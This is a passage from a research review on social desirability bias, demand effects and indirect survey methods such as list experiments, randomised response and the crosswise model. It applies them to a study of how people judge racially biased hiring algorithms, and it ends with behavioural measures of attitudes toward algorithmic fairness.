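The 1994 survey results also differed by type of question, which the average obscures. People underreported negative views by about 10 points on policy questions, such as Black leaders asking the government for help, but overreported them by about 10 points on personal matters, such as interracial dating or a Black family moving in next door. People have little obvious reason to exaggerate their objections to Black neighbours, so the second figure probably reflects noise or a fault in the method. Blair and colleagues suggest that either the list failed to conceal individual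 answers as intended or respondents really held the views they reported. If the policy result is sound, it may be more relevant here, because rating a hiring algorithm is closer to judging a policy than to choosing neighbours.

Blair and colleagues caution that list experiments are too imprecise to detect moderate bias reliably. The safer conclusion from their null results is that average biases of 10 or 15 points are unlikely on most topics. Their collection may also be missing experiments in which the method's assumptions failed, because researchers are reluctant to share such results. Of the 166 experiments with enough data to test for design effects, 160 passed.

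### Whose approval do respondents want?

Blair and colleagues attribute such differences between topics to the audience respondents have in mind. Their social reference theory sets out four conditions for the bias. A Russian who tells an interviewer that he approves of Vladimir Putin may be thinking of the state, which has made clear which answer it wants and can punish him. An American answering a question about Black neighbours is more likely to be thinking of the interviewer or herself, and risks embarrassment at worst. This fits the finding that the bias is large in answers about authoritarian regimes and small in answers about prejudice.

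People who take the same survey can have different ideas about who their answers are for. The Afrobarometer, a survey conducted in many African countries, ends by asking respondents who they think sent the interviewer. Some say the government, others a research institution or a political party, and the share who say the government varies widely by country. Experiments that randomly assign interviewers have found that the interviewer's race or gender can change people's answers.

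The theory also explains how an opinion with no racist motive can become sensitive. Someone may oppose affirmative action because she dislikes government intervention, but hide this view because she expects an interviewer to take it for racism. The hiring vignette could have a similar effect on a respondent who thinks the company should keep its biased algorithm because human recruiters would be worse. If she worries that the researchers will mistake this view for indifference to racism, she may give a harsher rating than she believes is right.

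### Workplace diversity and sexism

*Social desirability bias in attitudes towards sexism and DEI policies* (Boring and Delfgaauw, 2024) provides the strongest evidence of bias on a related subject. DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, and covers measures such as staff training and promotion quotas. In the summer of 2022, Boring and Delfgaauw surveyed 921 American and 703 French employees in five male-dominated industries, including finance and information technology. About half the respondents saw lists of four ordinary statements and one sensitive one, and counted how many they agreed with. The others counted only the ordinary statements they agreed with, and answered yes or no to the sensitive one separately.

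| Percentage who agree | US, asked directly | US, list estimate | France, asked directly | France, list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I dislike sexist jokes in the workplace" | 85.9 | 79.2 | 74.6 | 50.6* |
| Women have good reason to complain about sexism and sexual harassment at work | 89.6 | 79.4 | 98.6 | 74.2* |
| A woman promoted over a man is generally more competent | 77.4 | 60.1* | 79.5 | 60.8* |
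| DEI policies at work do more good than harm | 77.2 | 59.0* | 71.9 | 53.4* |

*\*Difference from the direct answers statistically significant at the 5% level.*

In both countries, support for DEI policies was about 18 points higher when people stated their view openly. The estimates are imprecise, and the true gap in the US could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points. But a list that ended with a harmless statement about having a Netflix subscription produced no significant gap in either country, which suggests that the list format alone did not create the differences.

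Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any opinion, could account for some of the gap. Agreement was the socially approved answer to all four sensitive statements, so acquiescent people would raise the direct figures even if they felt no social pressure. Boring and Delfgaauw chose this design because earlier research suggests that list experiments work better that way. The Netflix statement is a poor check for acquiescence because most people know whether they have a subscription.

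The difference in questions may explain why these results seem to conflict with the small biases found on racial prejudice. Many people oppose diversity policies and have reasons to keep quiet about it at work, and the 1994 survey also found underreporting on policy questions. On this evidence, social desirability is a greater concern for questions about affirmative algorithms, which resemble diversity policies, than for questions about an algorithm that marks down Black applicants. The sample behind these results was unusual, though, because the researchers kept only people who passed several checks on attention and speed, and 68% of the Americans who took the survey failed at least one.

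### Answers in public and under observation

Researchers can also test for misreporting by making answers less private and seeing what changes. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2021) reports an online survey that did this at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Students rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements on subjects such as reparations for slavery, Confederate statues and preferred pronouns. One randomly chosen group was promised complete anonymity, while the rest were given hints that other students in the study might see their answers together with their names.

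Students in the public group answered 0.24 standard deviations closer to the end of the scale that was more acceptable on campus. The same shift in the hiring study's ratings of distributive fairness would be about 0.36 points, roughly as large as the changes Lima and colleagues found when participants read about historical discrimination.

The comparison gives a sense of scale but does not estimate the bias in the hiring study. Participants in that study had no reason to expect other people to see their names, so they were closer to Braghieri's private group. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that public answers show roughly how far social pressure can push people, and that private answers may still contain some bias.

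Bischof, Allinger and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Test of the Most Promising Method to Capture Social Desirability*, tried to create social pressure at the start of ordinary online surveys. They tested several ways of making respondents feel observed, with 5,000 Americans and 3,000 Danes. Some of the treatments failed to convince people that anyone was watching. Others succeeded, but people's answers did not change, even on the questions where the researchers most expected bias.

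Successive versions of the paper draw different conclusions from this. In 2024 the researchers were certain that the questions suffered from social desirability bias, so they concluded that their method was too risky to use. *Can Social Desirability Be Manipulated in Online Surveys?*, another version, also calls the method unreliable. The latest, *Social Desirability Bias In Online Surveys*, concludes instead that researchers should worry less about the bias. Which conclusion one accepts depends on whether one trusts the earlier evidence of bias more than the new test. For online surveys, where people answer alone and seldom meet the researchers, the latest conclusion seems more plausible. But it applies only to social image, because telling people that someone is watching reveals little about what they would do to protect their self-image.

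A difference in audience may explain the contrast with Braghieri's students, who thought that people they might meet on campus would see their names. Survey respondents may not care what a distant observer thinks of them.

### Does the bias differ by politics or race?

In Santa Barbara, the gap between public and private answers was significantly larger among moderate and conservative students than among liberals, whose private views were presumably already closer to the campus norm. As a result, the two groups' views differed one and a half times as much in private as in public.

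Boring and Delfgaauw found no such pattern among employees. In the US, the estimated bias on DEI policies was 16 points for people on the left, 22 in the centre and 25 on the right, but each figure has a standard error of 11 or 12 points. Earlier studies they cite found more bias among Democrats on questions about women in politics and LGBT people at work. Political differences in bias probably depend on the topic and on whose opinion people care about, so researchers cannot assume that conservatives always hide more.

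There is even less evidence on whether misreporting differs by respondents' race. Among American employees, the estimated bias on DEI policies was 20 points for White respondents and 10 for people of colour. With only 168 people of colour in the sample, that difference could easily be due to chance. Braghieri's experiment did not find that White students misreported their views most, although this was the most common prediction among other students he asked.

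List experiments are unlikely to settle the question soon. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups' true views only if that difference is more than 20 points. Detecting a difference in how much the groups misreport also takes very large samples. A difference in misreporting matters for the hiring study because its main result is a contrast between White and non-White participants, which a bias shared equally by both groups would not by itself create.

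### Has the approved answer changed?

The socially approved answer can change quickly. Braghieri describes an experiment by Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, who found that Donald Trump's rise and 2016 election victory made people more willing to express anti-immigration views in public. They attribute this to people learning how many others shared those views, so private opinions need not have changed.

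The best evidence on race and diversity predates 2025. The list experiments that Blair and colleagues collected end in 2017, and Boring and Delfgaauw surveyed employees in 2022, so neither study can show which answer Americans in 2026 think others approve of. If people now get less approval for praising diversity policies than they did in 2022, the 18-point gap may have shrunk. In some workplaces it could have reversed, with employees hiding their support.

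A divided norm would be harder to notice than one that had changed. Suppose half the respondents feel pressure to condemn a biased algorithm and the other half feel pressure to dismiss the complaint. Both groups would misreport, but their errors could cancel out in the average, and a list experiment would then detect no misreporting. Blair and colleagues recommend asking respondents directly what they think the relevant audience wants to hear. In a survey on AI fairness, that would take one or two extra questions.

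### Other ways to ask a sensitive question

*Randomised response* protects people by adding chance to their answers. Each respondent privately flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads, but says "yes" if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is sincere. Suppose 1,000 people respond this way to the statement that the biased hiring algorithm is acceptable, and 400 say "no". About 500 people will have answered truthfully, and 400 of them reject the algorithm, so about 20% accept it.

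The procedure can make respondents suspicious. Bursztyn and colleagues cite experiments in which at least 79% of respondents said they had understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted that they guaranteed anonymity. Some studies that used a version of the method estimated that fewer than zero people had done something wrong, because some respondents who should have said "yes" because of a random outcome said "no".

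The *crosswise model* doesn't use a coin. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2020) used it in *Controlling social desirability bias* with 1,361 non-Muslim students at a German university. Some students said directly whether they agreed that "Many Muslim students behave in misogynist ways". Others saw that statement next to one about the month of their father's birth, such as "My father was born in November or December", which is true of 15.8% of people. These students said only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two statements, or with both or neither.

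The share of students choosing "both or neither" would be 84.2% if none agreed with the sensitive statement and 15.8% if all did. A result of 70% would therefore put agreement at about 21%, which is close to what the researchers found. Among students who answered directly, 10.9% agreed. The researchers also reversed the birth months for half of the crosswise group to check whether people preferred one answer regardless of its meaning, and found no sign of this.

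That check cannot detect people who answer at random. They would choose each option half the time, so the formula would put their agreement at 50% in both versions. If about a quarter of the students had done so, a true rate of 10.9% would have appeared as 21%. Meisters and colleagues acknowledge that careless answers and false positives could explain their result.

*Third-person questions* ask people about others instead of themselves. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students how much they and their peers used AI. The students reported 30 points more use among their peers than for themselves. KQED, a public broadcaster, notes that the students may have underreported their own use, overestimated that of their peers, or both. The same ambiguity would affect a question about how fair most people find a biased algorithm. Bursztyn and colleagues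 describe a more informative version in which some respondents estimate how many people *would say* they agree with a policy and others estimate how many *would truly* agree.

*Forgiving wording* makes the less approved answer easier to give. Before asking about the hiring algorithm, researchers could write: "People have different views on whether companies should use software with known flaws." Tests of such introductions have had mixed results. A long or moralising one may draw attention to how sensitive the subject is, and one that makes tolerance sound normal may encourage people to express tolerance they do not feel.

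Social desirability scales, such as the Marlowe–Crowne questionnaire, are supposed to identify people who tend to give flattering answers, so that researchers can adjust for it. In *Controlling social desirability bias*, Larson (2019) used data from a national American panel to show that such adjustments can change which demographic differences appear in the results. But someone with a high score may in fact be unusually considerate. The scales also measure a general tendency, and someone who exaggerates her good manners may still answer candidly about algorithms.

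*Conjoint designs* hide the sensitive subject among many others. Respondents choose between pairs of options whose features vary at random, and researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature matters. In a study of AI fairness, people might choose between two hiring algorithms that differ in cost, speed, accuracy and their treatment of Black applicants. Someone who picks the more biased one can say that she liked its accuracy. The political scientists Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto have studied whether this cover reduces social desirability bias. The cover would probably be less effective here than for less charged subjects, because a line about lower scores for Black applicants is likely to stand out among the other features.

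### Checks against the truth

Researchers often assume that the higher estimate of an undesirable view or behaviour is the more accurate one. This is reasonable only if indirect methods, such as list experiments, do not lead people without that view or behaviour to answer as if they had it. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that compared list experiments with records on individual respondents, and in both, the list experiments were less accurate than direct questions.

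The first, by Markhof and colleagues, is the Ugandan study in which most firms that evaded tax denied it when asked directly. A list meant to get more of them to admit it had a false positive rate (here, the share of firms reporting evasion that had not evaded tax) of about 18%, against 5% for the direct question. The researchers blame the complexity of the task and respondents' misunderstanding of it.

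In the second study, Kuhn and Vivyan compared survey answers about voting with official records. They found evidence that some respondents gave a plausible number without working through the list.

Such guesses bias the list estimate. People who pick a number at random from 0 to 4 will average 2, and those who pick from 0 to 5 will average 2.5. The difference of 0.5 makes it look as if half of the guessers agree with the sensitive statement. Suppose that 15% of respondents find the biased hiring algorithm acceptable and say so when asked directly, but one person in five guesses on the list. The list estimate will be 22%, and the researchers will report 7 points of social desirability bias where there is none.

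By the same arithmetic, about two thirds of the American employees would have had to guess to produce the entire 18-point gap on DEI policies, which is hard to believe of people who had passed strict attention checks. Guessing could still account for part of the gap. In questions about racial prejudice, guessing would tend to make people look as if they were hiding racist views whenever fewer than half admitted to them directly, so it is unlikely to explain why Blair and colleagues found no underreporting.

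Researchers discovered these errors using tax files and electoral registers. No such records exist for attitudes, and Blair and colleagues stress that their comparison of list and direct answers is not a validation study. If a list experiment found more tolerance of a biased hiring algorithm than a direct question did, researchers could not independently tell how much of the difference came from respondents answering more honestly and how much from them counting list items carelessly.

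## When does misreporting change the difference between framing conditions?

Researchers who run a framing experiment mainly want to know whether the framing changes people's answers, for example whether people judge a biased algorithm more harshly after reading about historical discrimination. They measure this by comparing average judgments between framing conditions, so misreporting that shifts every average equally doesn't change the difference. If it shifts the averages by different amounts, which survey researchers call differential misreporting, it can inflate the treatment effect, hide it or reverse it.

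### The bias in a difference

Let T be the average latent attitude in a framing condition and B the average bias, so that the average answer is T + B. With the subscript 1 for respondents who read the passage on discrimination and 0 for those who did not, the effect that researchers observe is:

observed effect = (T₁ + B₁) − (T₀ + B₀) = (T₁ − T₀) + (B₁ − B₀)

T₁ − T₀ is the true effect, and B₁ − B₀ is the error. Random assignment makes the two groups alike before they read anything, but B₁ may still differ from B₀ because the bias arises when people answer, and the passage they have read may affect it.

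Suppose the average latent attitude, on a scale from −3 to 3, is −0.8 without the passage and −1.2 with it, so the true effect is −0.4. The table shows what researchers would observe with different amounts of bias.

| Case | Bias without passage | Bias with passage | Average answer without passage | Average answer with passage | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bias | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −0.4 |
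| More bias with the passage | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Less bias with the passage | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Answers pressed against the floor | −1.5 | −1.3 | −2.3 | −2.5 | −0.2 |

If the bias is equal in both conditions, respondents look more critical than they are, but the estimated treatment effect is correct. If the passage adds to the pressure to disapprove, the effect looks twice as large as it is. If the passage reduces the pressure, a real effect can disappear or change direction. For example, if the bias shrank from −0.9 to −0.1, the averages would be −1.7 and −1.3, and the passage would seem to have made people more tolerant.

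A floor on the response scale can hide part of the passage's effect. For example, ten respondents might have latent attitudes of −3, −2, −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2 without the passage, for an average of −0.8. If the passage makes four of them one point more critical, moving one person from −2 to −3, one from −1 to −2, one from 0 to −1 and one from 1 to 0, the average falls to −1.2. But if everyone wants to answer two points more harshly than they feel and cannot go below −3, the people who moved from −2 to −3 and from −1 to −2 would answer −3 with or without the passage. Only the other two changes show up, so the observed effect is half the true one. All ten respondents feel the same pressure in both conditions, but the average bias is smaller after the passage because the scale leaves less room for it.

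A floor can also hide an effect when respondents answer honestly. Lima and colleagues thought this might explain the small effects in their hiring study. But ratings there probably still had some room to fall, because they were widely spread and White participants' ratings did fall. A floor also cannot explain why the other participants' ratings rose.

In *What I say depends on how you ask*, Bloem and Rahman (2024) found a distortion that changed the level of answers much more than a difference between groups. It came from wording rather than social approval. They asked 3,931 people in Bangladesh about mobile banking, randomly giving some respondents six statements such as "Mobile banking is trustworthy" and the rest the opposite statements. The wording changed the share of favourable answers by between 7 and 21 percentage points. On an index combining the six answers, the average for heads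 of household was 0.05 with one set of statements and −0.33 with the other, a change of sign that Bloem and Rahman emphasise. But the wording moved heads of household and other respondents by similar amounts. The gap between heads of household and other respondents was −0.24 with one set and −0.17 with the other, a change that could easily be due to chance.

### Why equal misreporting can still shrink an effect

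When a question has only two answers, the measured effect can be smaller than the true effect even if people misreport at the same rate in both conditions. Suppose 40% of respondents truly object to an algorithm when they don't see the passage, and 60% do when they see it. In both conditions, half of those who don't object say that they do. Without the passage, 30% of respondents falsely report an objection, which brings the total reporting one to 70%. With the passage, 20% falsely report one, and the total is 80%. The measured effect is therefore 10 percentage points, while the true effect is 20.

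The missing 10 points belong to people whom the passage persuaded but who would have claimed to object anyway. In general, if p is the share who truly object and m is the share of non-objectors who claim to object:

reported share = p + m(1 − p)

observed effect = (1 − m)(p₁ − p₀)

The misreporting rate m is the same in both conditions, but the bias is 30 points in one and 20 in the other because the second has fewer people who might misreport. Researchers could correct the measured effect by dividing it by 1 − m, but they rarely know m. The smaller effect is also harder to detect, and in this example they would need about three times as many respondents to detect it as reliably as the true effect.

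Something similar can happen on a rating scale if respondents compromise between their own view and the norm, as Bursztyn and colleagues assume. Suppose the approved answer is −3 and everyone answers halfway between it and their own view. Latent averages of −0.8 and −1.2 then become answers of −1.9 and −2.1, and the effect falls from −0.4 to −0.2. The effect shrinks because people with milder views move further toward the approved answer, even though nobody has reached the bottom of the scale and the norm is equally strong in both conditions.

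The common claim that bias "cancels out" in an experiment therefore depends on people shifting their answers by a fixed amount. If they instead move part of the way towards a norm that is the same in every framing condition, the measured effect of framing will be too small, but the bias will not create an effect where there is none.

A norm that changes with the framing is a more serious problem. Suppose respondents who don't read the passage think the approved answer is −2, while those who read it think it is −3. If everyone still gives an answer halfway between their true attitude and the approved answer, the averages are −1.4 and −2.1, and the observed effect is −0.7. Of this, −0.2 comes from the real change in attitudes and −0.5 from the change in the norm. If the passage had changed no one's attitude, the researchers would still have found an effect of −0.5.

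### What makes the bias differ between conditions

Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which some respondents learn that immigration does not harm the labour market. Those respondents may report more support for immigration because they have changed their minds, or because they have inferred from the information which answer the researchers approve of. The passage in the hiring study could have had either effect. It might also have had little effect on the perceived norm, since the vignette already says that an investigation found lower scores for Black applicants, and most people will know what they are supposed to think of that.

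The pressure can also differ between groups of respondents, which could affect the hiring study's contrast between White participants and everyone else. The passage distorts that contrast only if it changes the bias by different amounts in the two groups. If White participants always exaggerate their disapproval by half a point and others never do, the exaggeration cancels out when the framing conditions are compared. But the contrast is distorted if White participants start to exaggerate only after reading that companies have favoured people like them.

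A fixed norm could also create a false contrast if one group shifts its answers towards it more than the other. Suppose the passage truly lowers ratings by 0.4 points in both groups, but White participants answer halfway towards the norm while the others answer honestly. The observed effects would be −0.2 for White participants and −0.4 for the others. In the actual study, White participants' ratings fell and the others' rose. Shrinkage alone cannot produce effects in opposite directions, because it makes an effect smaller without reversing it.

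Bursztyn and colleagues recommend several ways to prevent, or at least detect, differential bias. They consider list experiments less suitable because the extra noise requires very large samples. One alternative is an obfuscated follow-up, in which researchers contact participants again for what looks like an unrelated survey. Haaland and Roth used this method to study attitudes to immigration. A participant who felt obliged to sound supportive just after reading the information should not feel obliged when the new researchers seem not to know what she read. Lima and colleagues contacted their participants again a month later, but to ask about their backgrounds and politics, so the follow-up cannot show whether the difference in fairness ratings persisted.

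Researchers can also disguise the purpose of the text. Hopkins and colleagues presented a correction about the size of the immigrant population as a question about whether respondents had heard a certain news story. Researchers can also collect outcomes only for whole groups, as Grigorieff and colleagues did by counting signatures on anonymous petitions in each condition. That protects individuals, but Lima and colleagues could not have compared White participants with others this way unless they had set up separate petitions for each group.

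The simplest check is to ask respondents at the end of the survey which answer they think is socially desirable. If respondents in both conditions give the same answer, a change in the perceived norm becomes a less likely explanation for the difference between conditions. Researchers can also test whether the treatment effect is larger among people who score high on a social desirability scale, but the result is hard to interpret because high scorers may care more about fairness as well as approval, which would give them a sincere reason to react more strongly.

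### Do participants try to please researchers?

Demand effects are a related source of differential misreporting, because a framing can easily reveal what the researchers hope to find. There is more experimental evidence on their size. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) told participants openly what result they hoped for and measured how far participants went along with it. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, using 11 standard tasks on matters such as risk-taking, effort and sharing money.

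In the weak version, the researchers told some participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. In the strong version, they told some participants that doing more would be a favour to the researchers, and told others the same about doing less. If these signals are stronger than any hint in the ordinary instructions, average behaviour free of demand effects should lie between the two groups' averages, which the researchers can then use as bounds.

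The bounds were 0.13 standard deviations apart on average with the weak signals and 0.6 with the strong ones. With weak signals, responses ranged from almost nothing for unpaid effort to 0.29 standard deviations for people deciding how much money to return to someone who had trusted them with it. On the hiring study's scale for distributive fairness, the average gaps for weak and strong signals would be about 0.2 and 0.9 points, respectively.

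de Quidt and colleagues also applied the method to a treatment effect, the extra effort that people make when they are paid for performance. The bounds from the weak signals spanned only about 11% of the estimated effect. Even with the strong signals, they excluded zero. When the researchers gave the paid and unpaid groups the same signal, to equalise their beliefs about the study's purpose, the estimates stayed within 10% of the original.

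Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, came closer to the subject of AI fairness. They repeated five earlier survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. According to their *Online Appendix for "Demand Effects in Survey Experiments"*, one of the five used résumés with names that suggested the applicant's race. Some of its participants read that the researchers expected White candidates to get more interviews because of historical advantages, while others read that the researchers expected African American candidates to do better because companies wanted more diverse workforces.

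This information did not alter the treatment effects in any of the five experiments. Offering some participants money to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce demand effects either. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that people have a limited ability to adjust their behaviour to a researcher's expectations. Faking a treatment effect is quite hard when each person sees only one version, because a participant would have to guess how the other group is answering and answer differently.

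Gaurav Sood suggests in *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that survey experiments may show no demand effects because many participants barely read the text and so don't notice what the researcher wants. If so, the absence of demand effects is a symptom of poor data, and a survey with more careful readers might have larger ones. The hiring study probably had careful readers. The researchers excluded only nine of its 725 recruits for failing basic checks, and participants had evidently taken in the explanations of how the algorithm learns. So inattention is a poor reason to dismiss demand effects in that study.

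*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a newer review of this research, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem, and that bounds work well where doubts remain. For the hiring study, de Quidt and colleagues' experiments suggest a demand effect of perhaps 0.2 points or less. That is small compared with the distance between the average rating and the middle of the scale, but not compared with the 0.27-point fall in White participants' ratings of distributive fairness. The estimate is rough, because most of the tasks in those experiments involved choices about money or effort rather than moral judgments.

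These results also do not show that social desirability bias is small. As de Quidt and colleagues point out, the answer participants consider moral may be unrelated to the researcher's objective. A respondent might ignore a sentence about what the researchers expect and still be reluctant to call a racist algorithm fair.

### If the framing had no effect, is bias unlikely?

In their paper on affirmative algorithms, Lima and colleagues answer the worry about social desirability by noting that their framings had no effect on judgments. This result counts against the idea that reading about historical discrimination pressured participants more to condemn biased algorithms, because that added pressure should have lowered ratings.

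But an observed effect of zero means only that the true effect and the difference in bias add up to zero. The result would look the same if all participants, with or without the passage, had exaggerated their disapproval by a full point. If the description of the algorithm already put strong pressure on respondents, the passage may not have increased it. A floor effect could also have hidden a change, at least for the algorithms people disliked most.

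Two real changes can also offset each other. Suppose the passage reminds people how biased human recruiters are, so that they privately judge the algorithm 0.3 points less harshly, but also makes them exaggerate their disapproval by 0.3 points more. The average answer would not change. The hiring study found offsetting shifts, though between groups rather than within people. Ratings of distributive fairness rose among non-White participants and fell among White participants, so the overall change was only about +0.05 points.

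The estimates are also too imprecise to exclude small differences in bias. For participants in the hiring study who received no explanation of how the algorithm learns, the 95% confidence interval for the passage's effect on distributive ratings runs from about −0.4 to 0.4 points. Combining the estimates for White and non-White participants, which cover all three versions of the explanation, narrows the interval to roughly −0.17 to 0.27. With that precision, the study would detect a true difference of 0.2 points less than half the time.

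Lima and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of half a standard deviation between framing conditions, or about 0.75 points. This is nearly four times the average gap that de Quidt and colleagues produced with weak signals. The null results therefore make it unlikely that the passages caused a large bias, unless a real change in attitudes offset it. They don't measure how much participants exaggerated across all conditions.

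### Would a demand effect have moved everyone?

In the hiring paper, Lima and colleagues argue instead that a strong demand effect should have appeared in all participants, not only White ones. This is a reasonable argument against a demand effect that works the same way for everyone, but it does not rule out one that affects only White participants.

Participants who read the same two paragraphs may differ in what they think the researchers want and in how much they care about providing it. A White participant may think the researchers want to know whether people like her will admit that companies have favoured them, and may want to show that she does. A Black participant has less reason to worry about seeming to defend discrimination against Black people. An Asian participant may think the study is about somebody else.

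Some evidence suggests that groups differ in this way, although it is not about race. In Braghieri's experiment, the prospect of an audience changed the answers of moderate and conservative students more than those of liberals. De Quidt and colleagues tested whether responsiveness to demand differed by gender, attention and source of participants. Lima and colleagues could have asked participants what they thought the study was about and compared the replies by race. Without such a check, their argument rests on an assumption that the racial split gives reason to question.

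### How much of the racial split could social desirability explain?

Social desirability or demand could plausibly explain why White participants became more critical. Either could shift answers in that direction, the effect is small enough for them to explain, and the passage gives White readers in particular a reason to distance themselves from discrimination. White participants also reacted more negatively than others to the explanation that algorithms can perpetuate human biases, by 0.56 points for distributive fairness and 0.69 for trust. Both differences are statistically significant. White participants may have been more eager to respond to any hint that they should be critical, or they may have learned something from the explanation that others already knew.

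Their answers to other questions do not settle the matter. White participants who had read the passage agreed more strongly than those who had not with statements that hiring is still marked by racial disparities. The difference was about 0.24 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. It could have arisen because those who had read the passage wanted to appear opposed to racism, or because chance had put more liberals in that group, as Lima and colleagues think it did.

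The rise in ratings among non-White participants is much harder to explain in this way. Both the passage and the vignette imply that a harsh answer is the approved one, yet these participants gave milder answers after reading the passage. People seldom move against a researcher's wishes. In their *Online Appendix*, de Quidt and colleagues compare the same participants' choices with and without a signal that the researchers wanted more of something. When dividing money with another person, 180 of 266 participants moved in the direction of the signal and 7 moved against it. In a task about risk, 146 of 247 moved with the signal and 16 moved against it.

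For non-White participants, the comparison with biased human recruiters that Lima and colleagues propose is a simpler explanation than social desirability bias. Social desirability bias could still explain their answers if the passage *reduced* it, which is the case in the table where the bias is smaller with the passage. Participants who did not read the passage may have exaggerated their disapproval to make sure that the researchers took discrimination seriously, while those who read it could answer more moderately because it had already acknowledged the problem. But one might then expect those who read it to agree less strongly that racial discrimination in hiring exists, and the passage hardly changed agreement (+0.01 points).

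For distributive fairness, the two groups moved apart by 0.66 points. The fall among White participants accounts for about 41% of this split, and the rise among non-White participants accounts for the rest. White participants' share of the split is 48% for procedural fairness, 43% for interpersonal fairness and 59% for trust. So even if their change came entirely from misreporting, roughly half of the split would remain unexplained. However, the rise among non-White participants was not significant in the ordinal regressions, so chance is a more serious alternative explanation for it than social desirability.

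### A similar inference in a study of jurors

Researchers outside AI also reassure readers by pointing out that conditions did not differ. American courts have begun to show jurors videos or read them instructions about implicit bias, meaning prejudice that people may not be aware of. In *White Participants' Perceptions of Implicit Bias Interventions in U.S. Courts* (Lawrence, Gittings and colleagues, 2025), 1,016 White Americans watched an educational video, watched a judge give instructions or watched neither, and then judged a civil case with a Black or White plaintiff. In a later part of the experiment, they said what they thought of courts using such videos and instructions.

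Lawrence and colleagues compared 14 measures across the conditions to see whether this earlier part had influenced people's opinions. The plaintiff's race affected none of the measures, and the videos and instructions affected two. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of an influence that would undermine their results.

The check suits its purpose of looking for side effects of the experiment, but it cannot show that the answers were honest. Overall, 91.2% of participants supported using these interventions in real trials, and all of them knew they were answering questions about bias in court. If most felt some pressure to approve, comparing the conditions would not reveal it. However, a little evidence suggests that making race more prominent did not change the ratings. Participants who had judged a Black plaintiff were more likely to mention race or ethnicity in their written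 comments than those who had judged a White plaintiff (30.0% against 20.4%), but the two groups' scores on the 14 measures did not differ significantly.

One of the two measures that did change was support for the interventions. On a six-point scale, it was 0.31 points higher among people who had watched an educational video and 0.30 points higher among those who had watched a judge than among people who had watched neither. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that participants who had seen no example may have pictured the diversity training that many people dislike. The videos may also have persuaded viewers, or shown them that courts expect good citizens to approve. The researchers treat the difference as harmless because it was expected, but it can still partly reflect a difference in social desirability bias between the groups.

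The researchers are more cautious about the verdicts. White participants who heard the judge's instructions were 1.65 times as likely to decide in favour of a Black plaintiff as those who heard only standard instructions. The instructions did not weaken the link between participants' racial bias and their verdicts, so the researchers say it is hard to know whether they reduced bias or merely made people answer in a more socially desirable way. The educational videos, which had raised stated support just as much, did not change the verdicts.

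## What do people do when they deal with algorithms that may be unfair?

A verdict in a mock trial is closer to real conduct than a rating on a scale, but it awards no real money. Some researchers go further and use behavioural measures, which record what people do when an algorithm advises, judges or manages them. If a participant's decision actually affects money or outcomes, for themselves or for someone else, it is also called a consequential choice.

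Research on AI fairness has mostly relied on ratings rather than behaviour. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a review of experiments in the field, found only a few studies that used behaviour to measure perceived fairness, for example by checking whether people followed a model's unfair recommendations.

The available behavioural measures fall into five types. The behaviour each type records may reflect a person's attitude to fairness, but it may also have other explanations.

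| What researchers record | What it could reveal about a fairness attitude | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker | Which of the two the person would rather be judged by | Expected gain, or a low opinion of the human |
| Following or overruling a recommendation | Whether an objection to bias is strong enough to change a decision | Trust in the algorithm's accuracy, haste, or not noticing the bias |
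| Paying, or giving up accuracy, for a fairer system | How much fairness is worth to the person | A fairer system that also benefits the person who pays |
| Refusing work or making less effort | Whether the person objects to how an algorithm treats workers | Low pay, disappointment or lack of confidence |
| Signing a petition or donating | Whether the person will act on behalf of others | General support for the cause, or a wish to look good |

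### Choosing who makes the decision

In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) let people choose whether an algorithm or a person would decide if they were hired. They recruited 744 Americans through Prolific as workers. Each spent two minutes on each of three tasks: solving pattern puzzles, counting zeros in a grid, and a "job task" that mixed the two. Each worker then competed with another to be hired, and the one hired earned an extra 50 pence. The algorithm had been trained on the results of at least 200 workers. The person was a "manager", another participant who had seen the results of 20 workers and earned £2 for picking the one who was better at the job task.

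The algorithm predicted performance in the job task with this formula:

predicted score = 2.6 + 0.33 × puzzle score + 0.39 × counting score − 0.34 × male

Here "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women. If a man and a woman have the same scores, the algorithm hires the woman. It also hires her if she solved one puzzle fewer, because a puzzle is worth only 0.33 points. Women did do slightly better at the job task than men with the same earlier scores, but the algorithm favoured women more than this difference justified. In pairs of workers with similar scores, women made up 62.6% of the better performers and 84.9% of the algorithm's hires. The algorithm still picked the better worker in 67% of cases, compared with 56% for the managers.

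The share of workers who chose the algorithm over a manager rose from 47% when it used gender to 59% when they knew it did not. Dargnies and colleagues see this as a preference against discrimination, whether it helps or harms the person choosing. Self-interest does not easily explain the increase, which remained after the researchers accounted for which gender workers expected the algorithm and the managers to favour. The increase was also no larger among workers who expected the algorithm to discriminate against their own gender.

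Self-interest did affect the choice in other ways. If a woman expected the algorithm to hire ten more men per hundred than the managers would, she was about 8 percentage points less likely to choose it, while a man with the same expectation was about 4 points more likely. Workers who were confident they had done well also chose it more often.

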